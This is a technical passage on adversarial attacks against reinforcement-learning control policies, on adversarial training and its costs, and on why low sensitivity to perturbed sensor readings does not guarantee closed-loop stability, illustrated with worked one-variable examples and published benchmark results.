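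The power-grid controller gives a milder example for a policy. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* also trained versions of it against each attack. The FGSM-trained version had no voltage violations in 50 test days under FGSM but 257 under PGD, so a test with FGSM alone would have missed them. The PGD-trained version had none under either attack. FGSM training was still worthwhile, since the policy without adversarial training had 5,437 violations under PGD.

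### Stronger attacks on policies

Attacks on policies have repeatedly looked strong until someone designed a better one. The first improvement was to the loss. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* that making the best action less likely need not make the worst action more likely, so they targeted the action with the lowest Q-value instead. Their attack follows the gradient of this loss, tries several step lengths and keeps the one that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value.

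On cart-pole and on mountain car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, this attack reduced the reward more than the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues. So did a search that tried random perturbations and kept the one that was worst according to the Q-values. Random search works well on these tasks because they have only four and two state variables, respectively. It also benefits from the better loss, so the comparison with FGSM is not purely between random search and gradients.

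Zhang and colleagues identified several weaknesses of attacks that use the critic from training. The critic may be inaccurate, or its gradients may be masked. The attacks also need a critic that estimates the value of each action, and some algorithms, including PPO, estimate only the value of each state. In 2020 the team proposed two alternatives.

The **maximal action difference (MAD)** attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the policy's action distribution. The loss that measures this change has zero gradient at the clean observation, so the attack adds random noise to its gradient steps.

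**Robust Sarsa** trains a new critic for the finished policy by observing its runs. A penalty keeps the critic's estimate from changing abruptly when the action changes slightly, because abrupt changes would give the attack poor directions.

The difference was large on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. Robust Sarsa cut a PPO policy's average reward from 4,620 to 914. The same policy earned 4,480 under random noise, 4,589 under the critic attack and 4,469 under MAD, so a tester who ran only those three would have reported a worst-case loss of about 3%.

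These attacks still choose each perturbation by a fixed rule. In principle, the exact worst case follows from an equation that looks ahead. For a plant without randomness and a policy that receives the state, the lowest achievable total reward W satisfies

W(x) = min over allowed δ of [ r(x, u) + γW(f(x, u)) ], with u = π(x + δ).

Here r is the reward for one step, and γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the true worst case. This bounds the worst case, but it requires computing the value at every state, which is feasible for a small grid but not for a robot with a hundred state variables.

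Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, approximated the solution with reinforcement learning. A second network chooses the perturbations, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. This attack requires no gradients from the policy. The team put "optimal" in quotation marks for the trained attacker because a neural network only approximates the optimal one.

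They also showed that smooth networks are not enough to make an agent robust. In a small grid world with an exactly optimal policy and no neural network, an attacker who shifted the observed position by one cell could make the agent hit a trap repeatedly. A policy with memory of past observations avoided almost all of the harm.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) made the learned attack more efficient with PA-AD, which splits it into two parts. One part learns which direction to push the policy's action, taking future rewards into account. The other uses gradients to find the observation that pushes the action furthest in that direction. Robots usually have far fewer action variables than observed ones, so the learning problem is smaller. In theory, PA-AD's optimal solution is the worst possible attack.

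Both papers tested the same PPO policy for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 111 observed quantities. The attacks could change each quantity, after rescaling, by at most 0.15. Each figure is an average over 50 runs.

| Attack | Year | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,687 |
| Random noise | – | 5,261 |
| Critic's gradient | 2017 | 4,934 |
| Maximal action difference | 2020 | 1,759 |
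| Robust Sarsa | 2020 | 268 |
| Learned attacker | 2021 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 2021 | −2,580 |

The robot lost 13% of its reward under the critic attack and moved in the wrong direction under the learned attacker, although the policy and the budget were the same.

No attack was strongest in every environment. On HalfCheetah, the learned attacker lowered the reward to −660 and PA-AD only to −356. On the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the learned attacker left the score at 20, while an attack using the loss of Huang and colleagues lowered it to −10 and PA-AD to −21. The learned attacker is optimal in theory, but on images its training did not converge to a good attack.

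### Adversarial training and its cost

Training a policy under attack to fix the weaknesses that attacks expose worked badly in its simplest form. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO policies with critic-based attacks on half or all of the steps. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the resulting policies could not do the task even without an attack. Their reward fell from 3,168 to 174 with attacks on half of the training steps, and to 6 with attacks on all of them.

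The team instead penalised the largest change in the action that any perturbation within the budget can cause. One version replaces the attack with a computed upper bound on this change, so it cannot miss a harmful perturbation. On a simulated inverted pendulum, an ordinary policy scored 1,000 without an attack and 92 under the strongest attack. Simple adversarial training left the score under attack at 39 or 82, while the penalty with upper bounds kept it at 1,000.

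A theorem motivates the penalty. The worst-case loss of total reward is at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · d,

where R is the largest possible reward per step in absolute value and d is the largest change in the action distribution, measured as the greatest change in the probability of any set of actions. This is an upper bound on the damage, but a loose one. For γ = 0.99 the factor in front of R · d is 19,802. The total reward always lies between −100R and 100R, so the bound is informative only if d is below about 1%.

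The next method, ATLA, alternates between training the policy and training an attacker. PA-ATLA does the same with PA-AD as the attacker. The table gives the Ant results from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, where the ATLA policy also has memory and is trained with a smoothness penalty.

| Training | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
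| PPO with the 2020 penalty | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Before PA-AD, the second and third policies appeared to keep more than half of their normal reward in the worst case. The last policy did well against PA-AD, but it had trained against that attack, and the table doesn't show how it would do against a new one.

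Robust training often reduces ordinary performance. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared standard training with training against the strongest attacker they could learn. The worst score is the lowest score under six attacks.

| Task | No attack: standard | No attack: robust | Worst score: standard | Worst score: robust |
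|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Robust training cut the ordinary reward by 32% to 72%. On HalfCheetah, the standard policy earned more under random noise (4,463) than the robust policy earned without an attack. An operator who expects sensor noise but no attacker might reasonably prefer the standard policy.

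Whether the conflict is unavoidable depends on what the attacker can do. If perturbations can make two states that need different actions look alike, a policy without memory cannot avoid some loss. If the perturbations never change which action is best, Li and colleagues argue, the same policy can be optimal with and without an attacker. In the simple one-variable plant, the same gain, k = 1.2, brings the state to zero fastest and gives the smallest worst-case deviation under sensor errors.

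Li and colleagues attribute the measured loss to training. A very strong attacker creates many points where the policy is robust but mediocre and where small changes to its weights bring no improvement, so training gets stuck. Their remedy, BARPO, varies the attacker's strength during training, and they report that it consistently outperforms plain robust training.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* takes a related approach, adjusting the attack strength to the situation. In its example, an agent must cross a narrow bridge. If an attacker hides all useful information during the crossing, no policy can succeed and the agent learns nothing. The method therefore limits each attack so that a chosen fraction of the gap between normal and worst-case reward remains achievable. The resulting policies were robust over a wide range of attack strengths and kept their normal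 performance.

The voltage controller showed no such trade-off. Its average daily reward without an attack was −7.11 after ordinary training, −6.88 after FGSM training and −6.73 after PGD training. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* suggests that the perturbed readings exposed the policy to a wider range of conditions.

### How close strong attacks come

Strong attacks can nevertheless come very close to the true worst case, as researchers could confirm in some experiments. On the cart-pole where the minimum harmful noise was 1.6%, the trained attacker succeeded at 1.65%. In the other cart-pole study, the designed sequence reached the proven upper limit at low attack levels. FGSM itself finds the exact worst case for linear loops when it perturbs the whole sequence.

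Results for networks trained on PGD have also held up. Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in the training method of Mądry and colleagues and measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had found with 20 steps of PGD. Raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 did not further reduce the reward of the most robust Atari policies of Zhang and colleagues.

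An attack that adapts to the defence, takes many steps and restarts from many points gives good evidence about the worst case. If several different attacks of this kind agree, a much worse perturbation is less likely to exist, but it is hard to say how much less likely, because the attacks may all miss the same perturbations. Adding more steps, for instance, only tests whether the search has converged on the loss it uses. For Ant, nobody knows the true worst case, so the gap between it and the PA-AD result is unknown.

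### Checks on an attack result

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack failed because of poor gradients. Most of them also apply to controllers, and several appear in the experiments above.

| Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The PGD-trained voltage policy earned −9.16 under FGSM and −8.49 under PGD |
| An attack without access to the network beats one with access | Inception v3 made more errors on perturbations from another network |
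| Random search succeeds where gradients fail | Random search beat FGSM on the cart-pole and mountain car |
| A larger budget does no more damage | The PPO policy for the motorway kept its full reward at every budget |
| An unlimited attack does not always succeed | No direct equivalent for some controllers |

A warning sign needs an explanation, but it does not prove masking. For instance, the voltage attacks tried to steer the policy towards a bad action rather than minimise the reward directly, and the motorway policy probably ignored its observations.

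The last sign is less reliable for controllers than for classifiers. An unlimited attacker can replace an image of a cat with one of a dog, so every classifier should fail, but even an unlimited attack may not make a controller fail. For example, if the plant is x[t+1] = 0.5x[t] + u[t] and the action never exceeds 1 in size, a state that starts between −2 and 2 stays there whatever the policy observes.

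For a policy, the tester should also confirm that the gradient is not zero and compute it through everything between the sensor and the command, including filters. In the benchmark by Mohan and colleagues, averaging the last three observations raised the LunarLander SAC policy's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. But the benchmark's software gives the attack the observation and the policy but not the filter, so an attacker who accounts for the averaging might undo some of the gain.

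It also helps to use several losses, include a learned attacker and report the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran hundreds of attackers against each policy. Because training results vary, they trained 21 policies for each method and reported the one with median robustness.

The absence of all five signs does not prove that a defence does not rely on obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the network. They found that the list does not identify every case, although researchers had begun to treat it as sufficient proof.

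## Why low sensitivity does not make a loop stable

Suppose a verifier has proved that no perturbation within the budget, including those that FGSM and PGD miss, changes the policy's action by more than a small amount. The closed loop can still be unstable, because the proof covers only how the policy responds to a change in its reading, while stability depends on how the plant and policy together respond to a change in the true state.

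### The sensitivity that an unstable plant needs

In the one-variable plant, x[t+1] = 1.2x[t] + u[t], compare two runs that start from different states x and x′. After one step, the distance between them is

|1.2(x − x′) + π(x) − π(x′)|.

The plant stretches the distance by 20%, and only a difference between the two actions can shrink it again. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L, the actions differ by at most L|x − x′|, so the new distance is at least

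(1.2 − L)|x − x′|.

When the policy's Lipschitz constant L is below 0.2, the runs move apart at every step, so no equilibrium can be stable, whether the policy is linear or not. For this plant, proving that L is below 0.2 therefore also proves that the loop is unstable.

A policy that always outputs the same action is the extreme case of low sensitivity. Its gradient is zero everywhere, so FGSM adds no perturbation, and a verifier could certify it against perturbations of any size. With u = 0, the state grows by 20% per step. Any other constant c moves the equilibrium to −5c, and the state's distance from that point also grows by 20% per step.

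The table compares policies of the form u = −kx, each run from x[0] = 0.01 without an attack. The second column shows how much a perturbation of 0.01 can change the action.

| Gain k | Change in the action | Closed-loop factor | Size of the state after 20 steps | Size of the state after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.38 | About 828,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.067 | About 138 |
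| 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.0012 | Below 0.000001 |
| 1.2 | 0.012 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 0.021 | −0.9 | 0.0012 | Below 0.000001 |

Ranking these policies from least to most change in the action would put the two unstable loops first. The policy with k = 0.1 is one-twelfth as sensitive as the policy with k = 1.2, but its state diverges, while k = 1.2 brings the state to zero in one step.

This matters for training methods that penalise sensitivity, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues. A constant policy minimises such a penalty, so if training uses runs of a fixed length, a heavy enough penalty could push the gain in this plant below 0.2. The reward counteracts the penalty, and it was evidently strong enough on Zhang and colleagues' inverted pendulum, where the penalised policy kept its full score. The risk is specific to plants that need active control, because a plant that settles by itself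 can tolerate a policy that barely responds.

### Divergence that a short test misses

With k = 0.1, the state grows by only 10% per step. Suppose a tester starts the loop at 0.01 and fails any run in which the state exceeds 1. Without an attack, the state first exceeds 1 at step 49.

An attack makes this happen only slightly sooner. If ε = 0.01, the worst sequence of errors is a constant one, because every push then moves the state in the same direction. The state reaches 0.125 after 20 steps and 0.90 after 40, and exceeds 1 at step 42. A 40-step test would therefore pass this unstable loop even if the attacker found the worst sequence.

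A longer test catches only the loops that diverge fast enough. The number of steps needed to grow from 0.01 to 1 is

ln(100) / ln(1.2 − k),

rounded up. This gives 463 steps for k = 0.19 and 4,608 for k = 0.199, and the number grows without limit as k approaches 0.2. A tester can do better by checking whether the state is shrinking. In a noiseless simulation with k = 0.1, two successive states are enough to reveal the growth. Sensor noise makes slow growth harder to recognise.

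Some of Wang and colleagues' cart-pole policies failed in this way. They earned a perfect reward over the training horizon but later became unstable. *React to Surprises* (2025) reports that policies built from LSTMs, a type of network with an internal memory, also became unstable at test time when they ran for longer than the training runs. Their training was erratic, with large spikes in the cost whenever an update produced a destabilising policy. The paper proposes a design that guarantees closed-loop stability by construction, regardless of how training goes.

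### Limited actions

The policy u = −x, clipped to the range from −1 to 1, gives a closed-loop factor of 0.2 near the equilibrium, so the state converges quickly there. Further out, the action stays at its limit, and only states between −5 and 5 converge, as with the clipped policy of gain 0.7.

At x = 6 the plant moves to 1.2 × 6 − 1 = 6.2, then to 6.44, and after 20 steps the state is about 43. The policy's gradient is zero throughout. In an earlier example, an attacker got round a clipped gradient by ignoring the limit when computing it, but that doesn't help here. Any reading of 1 or more produces the same action, so at x = 6 an attacker would have to lower the reading by more than 5 to change the action. A verifier could truthfully certify the action at x = 6 for every budget up to 5.

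Sensitivity also does not show which starting states converge and which diverge. At x = 3 and x = 6 the policy outputs the same action, −1, with the same zero gradient, but the loop converges from x = 3 and diverges from x = 6. The policy is most sensitive within 1 of the equilibrium, where a perturbation of 0.1 changes the action by 0.1. The loop also works best there, so ranking states by sensitivity would mark the safest ones as the most vulnerable.

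Whether a tester sees the failure depends on the starting states. Runs that start between −4 and 4 all converge, with or without a small perturbation of the readings. A single run from x = 6 shows the failure without any attack.

### An unstable mode that the perturbation never excites

Add a second state variable that the action does not affect:

x₁[t+1] = 1.2x₁[t] + u[t]
x₂[t+1] = 1.1x₂[t]

Let the policy be u = −1.2y₁, where y₁ is the measured value of x₁. An attacker who changes y₁ by up to ε can move x₁ by at most 1.2ε, and the effect disappears one step later. The perturbation reaches the plant only through the action, so it never affects x₂.

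If the test starts with x₂ = 0, this variable stays at zero, so neither a longer run nor a stronger attack can reveal the instability. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it grows exactly like the state of the k = 0.1 loop, to about 138 after 100 steps, but a tester who records only x₁ would not see this growth.

Control theorists call an independent pattern of motion like this a mode. Wang and colleagues exclude hidden unstable modes by assuming that the plant is stabilisable, meaning that the action can influence every unstable mode, and detectable, meaning that every unstable mode eventually shows up in the measurements. The example violates the first assumption, and also the second if the only sensor reads x₁.

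The assumptions concern the plant, so a policy can still leave a mode uncontrolled even when it could control it. Suppose a second motor acts on x₂, sensors read both variables, and the policy always leaves the second motor off. The plant satisfies both assumptions, but the loop is as unstable as before, and perturbed readings still cannot excite x₂. Reinforcement learning could produce such a policy if the reward depended only on x₁.

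### Stable loops with little robustness

The converse also fails, since an asymptotically stable loop can still react badly to small errors. For example, the loop with k = 2.1 can amplify an alternating sensor error to 21 times its size.

In a short test, the stable loop with k = 2.1 can look worse than the unstable loop with k = 0.1. If both loops start at 0.01, ε = 0.01, and the attacker uses the worst sequence for each, the stable loop's state can reach 0.186 after 20 steps, while the unstable loop's can reach only 0.125. From step 25 on, the unstable loop's worst-case state is larger and keeps growing, while the stable loop's never exceeds about 0.21.

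Some asymptotically stable loops tolerate no error. One contrived example is a plant with two state variables, where each step sets x₁ to 0 and x₂ to the action. The policy outputs 0 if its reading of x₁ is exactly 0, and otherwise outputs the length of the measured state. With exact readings, any starting state x reaches (0, 0) within two steps, passing through (0, ‖x‖) if x₁ is not already 0.

If every reading of x₁ has an error of one billionth added to it, the reading is never exactly zero. From (0, 1) the policy then outputs slightly more than 1 instead of 0, and it does so again at every later step, so the state never gets closer to the equilibrium. This happens because the policy jumps at x₁ = 0, where an arbitrarily small change in the reading changes the action by 1. A test with random noise would reveal this fault immediately.

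#### Model predictive control

Such jumps can arise in model predictive control, which many neural policies imitate, because a tiny change in the state can make a completely different plan the best one. Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003) constructed examples in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* where the loop is asymptotically stable but its stability has no robustness. In these examples, the optimisation either includes limits on the state or covers only a short time ahead and requires the plan to end in a given place. Teel, one of the team, writes in the talk abstract *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* that arbitrarily small disturbances can hold the state a fixed distance from the equilibrium.

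These cases are exceptions. In *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) summarise a later paper by the same team, which showed that model predictive control is robust for linear plants with quadratic costs and linear constraints, and for continuous nonlinear plants if the control law is continuous. Allan and colleagues also proved that a controller can tolerate small errors in both the plant and the measurements even if its control law is discontinuous. Their result requires a continuous plant model and continuous costs, and it replaces strict limits on the state with penalties. Rawlings (2025) gives a similar proof in *Nonlinear model predictive control* and notes that neither the control law nor the lowest achievable cost needs to vary continuously with the state.

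Standard neural networks are continuous functions, so a network that imitates a discontinuous control law replaces the jump with a steep slope, which FGSM can find. If the resulting loop is asymptotically stable and the plant is continuous, the loop tolerates some error, but that error may be far smaller than the noise of any real sensor.

#### A tolerance that shrinks with distance

Continuity does not guarantee one tolerance for all starting states. Teel and Hespanha (2004), in *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity*, give a loop with two state variables:

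x₁[t+1] = h(x₁[t]x₂[t]) · x₁[t]
x₂[t+1] = d[t]

Here d is a disturbance and h is a continuous function whose absolute value never exceeds 2, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 2. Without a disturbance, from any starting state, x₂ is zero after one step and x₁ is zero after two.

Suppose instead that the loop starts at x₁ = 1,000 and x₂ = 0.001, so that their product is 1, and that the disturbance starts at 0.0005 and halves at each step. The disturbance makes x₂ halve at each step, while x₁ doubles because h(1) = 2. Their product stays at 1, so x₁ never stops doubling. After ten steps x₁ is 1,024,000, although the ten disturbances add up to less than 0.001.

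The attacker can achieve this with a smaller disturbance by starting further from the equilibrium. The loop therefore tolerates disturbances up to some positive size on any bounded region, but no single positive bound works for every state. The disturbance in this example acts on the plant, whereas FGSM changes only the readings the policy receives.

### Accurate networks that fail to stabilise the plant

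The counterexamples so far use simple policies chosen to make a point. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues found a similar mismatch in trained networks, some of which were very accurate but failed to stabilise the 64-state fluid-flow model described earlier.

They varied the amount of training data from 8 to 128 optimal trajectories and ran ten trials for each amount, with different data and starting weights. Every network had five hidden layers of 32 neurons. They then examined each controller in two ways.

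1. They found the equilibrium of the closed loop near the target, linearised the loop there and computed its eigenvalues, which show whether the equilibrium is stable.
2. They recorded the largest distance from the target at the end of any of the 100 simulated runs. A controller that failed in even one run counted as unreliable.

Ordinary networks needed high accuracy to make even the equilibrium stable. Stability in the simulations also improved with accuracy, but only on average. The simulations started from deliberately difficult states, since a network may be less accurate at the edge of its training region.

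Designs with a built-in linear controller did much better. The linear part was a linear quadratic regulator, the optimal controller for the plant's linear approximation near the target. In the design called u-QRnet, the action before clipping is

u = u_f − K(x − x_f) + N(x) − N(x_f),

where x_f is the target state, u_f is the action that holds the plant there, K is the regulator's gain and N is the neural network. Every controller of this type stabilised the plant in all 100 runs, including those trained on little data that had very low test accuracy. A second new design, which puts the linear term into an estimate of future cost, was equally reliable. In an older design with a similar linear part, all but two controllers succeeded.

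Test accuracy measures how close the actions are to the optimal ones, but the stability of an equilibrium depends on how quickly the action changes as the state moves away from it. An accurate network can therefore have the wrong slope at the equilibrium. For example, the small ripple added earlier to the one-variable policy changed the action by at most 0.02 but made the equilibrium unstable. The linear term supplies roughly the right slope from the start.

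Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues also offer a probabilistic explanation for the failures away from the equilibrium. If the network's largest error in a region is below a threshold, runs that start close enough to the target end up within a distance of it proportional to that error. The threshold depends on how strongly the optimal loop converges and how strongly the action affects the plant. But a tester knows only the largest error among the test points, which can be smaller than the largest error in the region.

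If a random test point misses the region of large errors with probability F, N independent points all miss it with probability Fᴺ. If that region takes up a millionth of the volume, 66,060 independent points (the size of the test set) would all miss it with a probability of about 94%. The actual test points came from whole trajectories, so they were not independent, but the example shows how easily a test can miss a small region. The problem gets worse in many dimensions. Feedback in the closed loop may carry the state into such a region.

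Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues tested the networks' accuracy and did not attack them with FGSM, so their experiment does not show how often a network that survives FGSM fails to stabilise its plant. An FGSM test of the action has the same limitation as the accuracy test, because both check the network's output at individual inputs without involving the plant.

### Chaotic loops with high rewards

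Walking and running robots have no equilibrium to return to, so researchers need another way to measure stability. One is the largest Lyapunov exponent. If two runs start a tiny distance D₀ apart and are D apart after t steps, the exponent is approximately

(1/t) · ln(D/D₀).

A plant with n state variables has n Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction, and their sum gives the growth rate of a small volume of states. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Rory Young and Nicolas Pugeault, uses the largest exponent and the sum to classify closed loops.

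| Largest exponent | Sum of exponents | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable: nearby runs converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic: nearby runs separate but stay within a bounded region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable: runs diverge |

Young and Pugeault trained policies for seven simulated tasks with three algorithms: SAC, the similar algorithm TD3, and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the plant and plans with it. They estimated the exponents from 1,000-step runs, using initial differences of 0.0001.

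SAC and TD3 produced stable loops on the three simplest tasks: moving a point mass, balancing a pole, and swinging up a pole. On the four tasks with a walking or running robot, all three algorithms produced chaotic loops. In one SAC example, two-legged walkers started with torso angles about a thousandth of a degree apart. Their motions had clearly diverged after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed considerably.

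The table gives the results for Dreamer V3, with and without a training penalty that Young and Pugeault designed to reduce chaos. The penalty uses several possible futures that the learned model predicts from the same state, and it discourages actions that make them spread apart. The highest possible reward is 1,000.

| Task | Reward | Exponent | Reward with penalty | Exponent with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
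| Point mass | 869.5 | 0.033 | 880.5 | −0.028 |
| Pole, balance | 978.6 | 0.025 | 970.5 | 0.023 |
| Pole, swing-up | 781.4 | 0.015 | 866.4 | 0.024 |
| Walker, stand | 973.0 | 0.169 | 961.6 | 0.065 |
| Walker, walk | 948.6 | 0.161 | 950.7 | 0.141 |
| Walker, run | 646.3 | 0.135 | 698.4 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah, run | 737.7 | 0.034 | 675.2 | 0.028 |

The walking policy earned 95% of the highest possible reward, even though small differences grew by about 17% per step (an exponent of 0.161). In the unstable loop with k = 0.1, they grew by only 10% per step (an exponent of ln 1.1, or 0.095). Unlike that loop's state, the walker's state stays bounded, so the robot can keep walking even though nobody can predict its exact posture far ahead.

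The penalty lowered six of the seven exponents, but only the point mass became stable. When the researchers added random noise to the observations, the penalised policies earned clearly more reward than the ordinary ones on four of six tasks and about the same on the other two. Among these policies, less chaotic loops tended to tolerate noise better.

#### Unconstrained parts of the state

*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) traces the chaos to rewards that constrain only part of the state. The reward for a walking humanoid depends on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so training does little to make the policy control the rest of the body precisely. This resembles the case of the policy that left its second motor off because its reward depended only on x₁.

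Their remedy fine-tunes a finished policy in three steps.

1. Run the policy from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each, and keep the run with the highest reward as a reference.
2. Replace the task's reward with one that depends on the distance between the robot's next observation and the next point of the reference run. It is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
3. Continue training with the new reward, which covers every observed variable.

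The table gives some of the results.

| Algorithm and task | Reward before | Reward after | Exponent before | Exponent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, walker walk | 975.7 | 974.4 | 0.066 | 0.005 |
| SAC, humanoid walk | 919.6 | 939.7 | 0.192 | 0.003 |
| PPO, walker walk | 960.5 | 903.8 | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| PPO, humanoid walk | 27.6 | 3.7 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Young and Pugeault state that the exponent fell by about an order of magnitude for both algorithms. Their figures support this only for SAC, where it fell by a factor of 8 to 56. For PPO, it fell by a factor of at most about 3, and rose on one task.

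All the exponents remained positive, but the smallest may not indicate chaos. An exponent of 0.0034 means that a difference grows about thirtyfold over 1,000 steps. Two robots walking at slightly different speeds also drift apart, in proportion to time and without chaos, and a calculation of limited length can hardly distinguish this drift from slow exponential growth.

The PPO humanoid shows that a low exponent can accompany very poor control. Before fine-tuning, its exponent was a sixteenth of the SAC humanoid's, but it earned less than 3% of the possible reward, presumably because it soon fell over. In the 2024 study, a controller that took no action showed the same pattern. Its largest exponent was zero on all seven tasks, and its rewards were far below those of the trained policies. An uncontrolled pole falls from upright, but an exponent averaged over a long run does not reflect that.

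Unlike the sensitivity of the policy's output, the exponent describes the whole closed loop. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the exponent depends on the plant's dynamics, the actuators and the damping as well as on the policy. But the exponent measures how the loop responds to a single small change in the state, and a persistent attack can have a larger effect. In the one-variable plant, the loops with k = 0.3 and k = 2.1 have the same exponent, ln 0.9, or about −0.105. The worst sequence of sensor errors moves the state by 3ε in the first loop and by 21ε in the second.

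## Conditions under which robustness implies stability

A bound on the policy's sensitivity can help prove that a loop is stable, but only together with a matching bound on the plant. There are several ways in control theory to combine these bounds, and all of them require upper bounds that hold for every permitted perturbation.

### Bounded responses in linear loops

In a linear loop, robustness over infinite time comes close to implying asymptotic stability. Suppose that the loop starts at zero and that some number M limits an output z at every step, for every sequence of disturbances of size at most ε. The sign attack on a whole sequence can push z[T] to

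ε(|φ[1]| + |φ[2]| + … + |φ[T]|),

where φ is the impulse response from the disturbance to z. This total can never exceed M, however large T is, so φ[j] must fade to zero as j grows. A mode whose eigenvalue has magnitude 1 or more would leave a part of φ that never fades, provided that two assumptions hold.

- The disturbance reaches every such mode.
- The output reveals every such mode.

Under these assumptions all eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1, and the loop is asymptotically stable.

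The one-variable plant x[t+1] = 1.2x[t] + u[t] with u = −ky illustrates both the rule and its limits. With k = 0.2, the loop is not asymptotically stable. A constant error ε in the reading moves the state by 0.2ε per step, so the response is unbounded, as expected. With k = 0, the loop is unstable, but the response to sensor error is bounded because the error cannot reach the state. A disturbance that acts directly on the plant would reach the unstable mode under any policy, so it is the better test input.

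The words "over infinite time" also matter. The loop is stable at k = 2.1, but at k = 0.199 the state grows by 0.1% per step.

| Gain k | Worst deviation after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 21.0ε | 21ε | 21ε |
| 0.199 | 20.9ε | 342ε | Unbounded |

After 100 steps, the unstable loop still looks slightly better than the stable one. To rule out later growth, the tester needs a bound on the rest of the impulse response. For this plant, that bound follows from the closed-loop factor 1.2 − k. The same factor determines whether the loop is stable, so no attack is needed.

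A nonlinear loop can stay bounded under every bounded disturbance and still have an unstable equilibrium. The loop under the policy with a small ripple, u = −0.7y + 0.02 sin(50y), is an example.

### The small-gain theorem

The small-gain theorem applies to nonlinear policies. It treats the loop as two parts that pass signals to each other and shows that the signals stay bounded if they shrink on each trip round the loop.

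Let G be the plant's peak gain from the action to the reading, and suppose that the policy satisfies |π(y)| ≤ γ|y|. Let W be the largest reading that the perturbation could cause if the action were always zero, and let Y be the largest reading up to some time T. The action never exceeds γY, so it adds at most GγY to the reading. Starting from a zero state, this gives

Y ≤ GγY + W, and so Y ≤ W/(1 − Gγ) if Gγ < 1.

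The bound does not depend on T, so it holds for all time. Without a perturbation, applying the same reasoning to later and later parts of a run shows that the reading converges to zero from any starting state.

Wang and colleagues use a version of this theorem as the baseline for their cart-pole study. It rests on four assumptions.

- The plant is linear and stable without control.
- The bound γ holds for every reading in a stated range.
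- The resulting bound on Y lies within that range.
- Any model error also has a bounded gain, and the extra loop that it creates passes its own small-gain test.

For the stable plant x[t+1] = 0.5x[t] + u[t], the peak gain is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the theorem applies to any policy with γ below 0.5. This limit is exact for policies that push the state away from zero, since the loop stops converging at u = 0.5y. It is too strict for policies that push the state toward zero, because a gain measures the size of a response but not its direction. For example, the linear policy u = −0.7y multiplies the state by −0.2 at each step, which converges faster than no control, but the theorem does not cover it because 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 is above 1.

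Wang and colleagues also give a version that uses the H∞ norm instead of the peak gain, for perturbations whose squared sizes have a finite sum. Such a perturbation must shrink toward zero, so this version does not cover a persistent FGSM attack.

### A stabilising linear gain plus a residual

An unstable plant has an infinite peak gain, so it can never satisfy the small-gain condition directly. The usual solution is to split the policy into a linear part that stabilises the plant and a residual containing the rest. The small-gain theorem then applies to the stabilised plant and the residual.

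For x[t+1] = 1.2x[t] + u[t], take a linear gain of 1.2:

u = −1.2y + r(y), with r(0) = 0.

Suppose that the slope of r never exceeds L in size. With exact readings, y = x and the linear part cancels the plant's growth, leaving x[t+1] = r(x[t]). Hence

|x[t+1]| ≤ L|x[t]|.

If L < 1, the state converges to zero from every starting point, and V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function.

Now let the reading be y = x + δ with |δ| ≤ ε. The next state is −1.2δ + r(x + δ), so

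|x[t+1]| ≤ L|x[t]| + (1.2 + L)ε.

Applying this repeatedly shows that the state ends up within

(1.2 + L)ε / (1 − L)

of zero, or 3.4ε for L = 0.5. The table compares this bound with the worst sequence of errors for the two linear residuals of slope L, one of which weakens the linear part while the other strengthens it.

| L | Final bound | Worst case for r = +Ly | Worst case for r = −Ly |
|---|---|---|---|
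| 0 | 1.2ε | 1.2ε | 1.2ε |
| 0.5 | 3.4ε | 1.4ε | 3.4ε |
| 0.9 | 21ε | 3ε | 21ε |
| 0.99 | 219ε | 21ε | 219ε |

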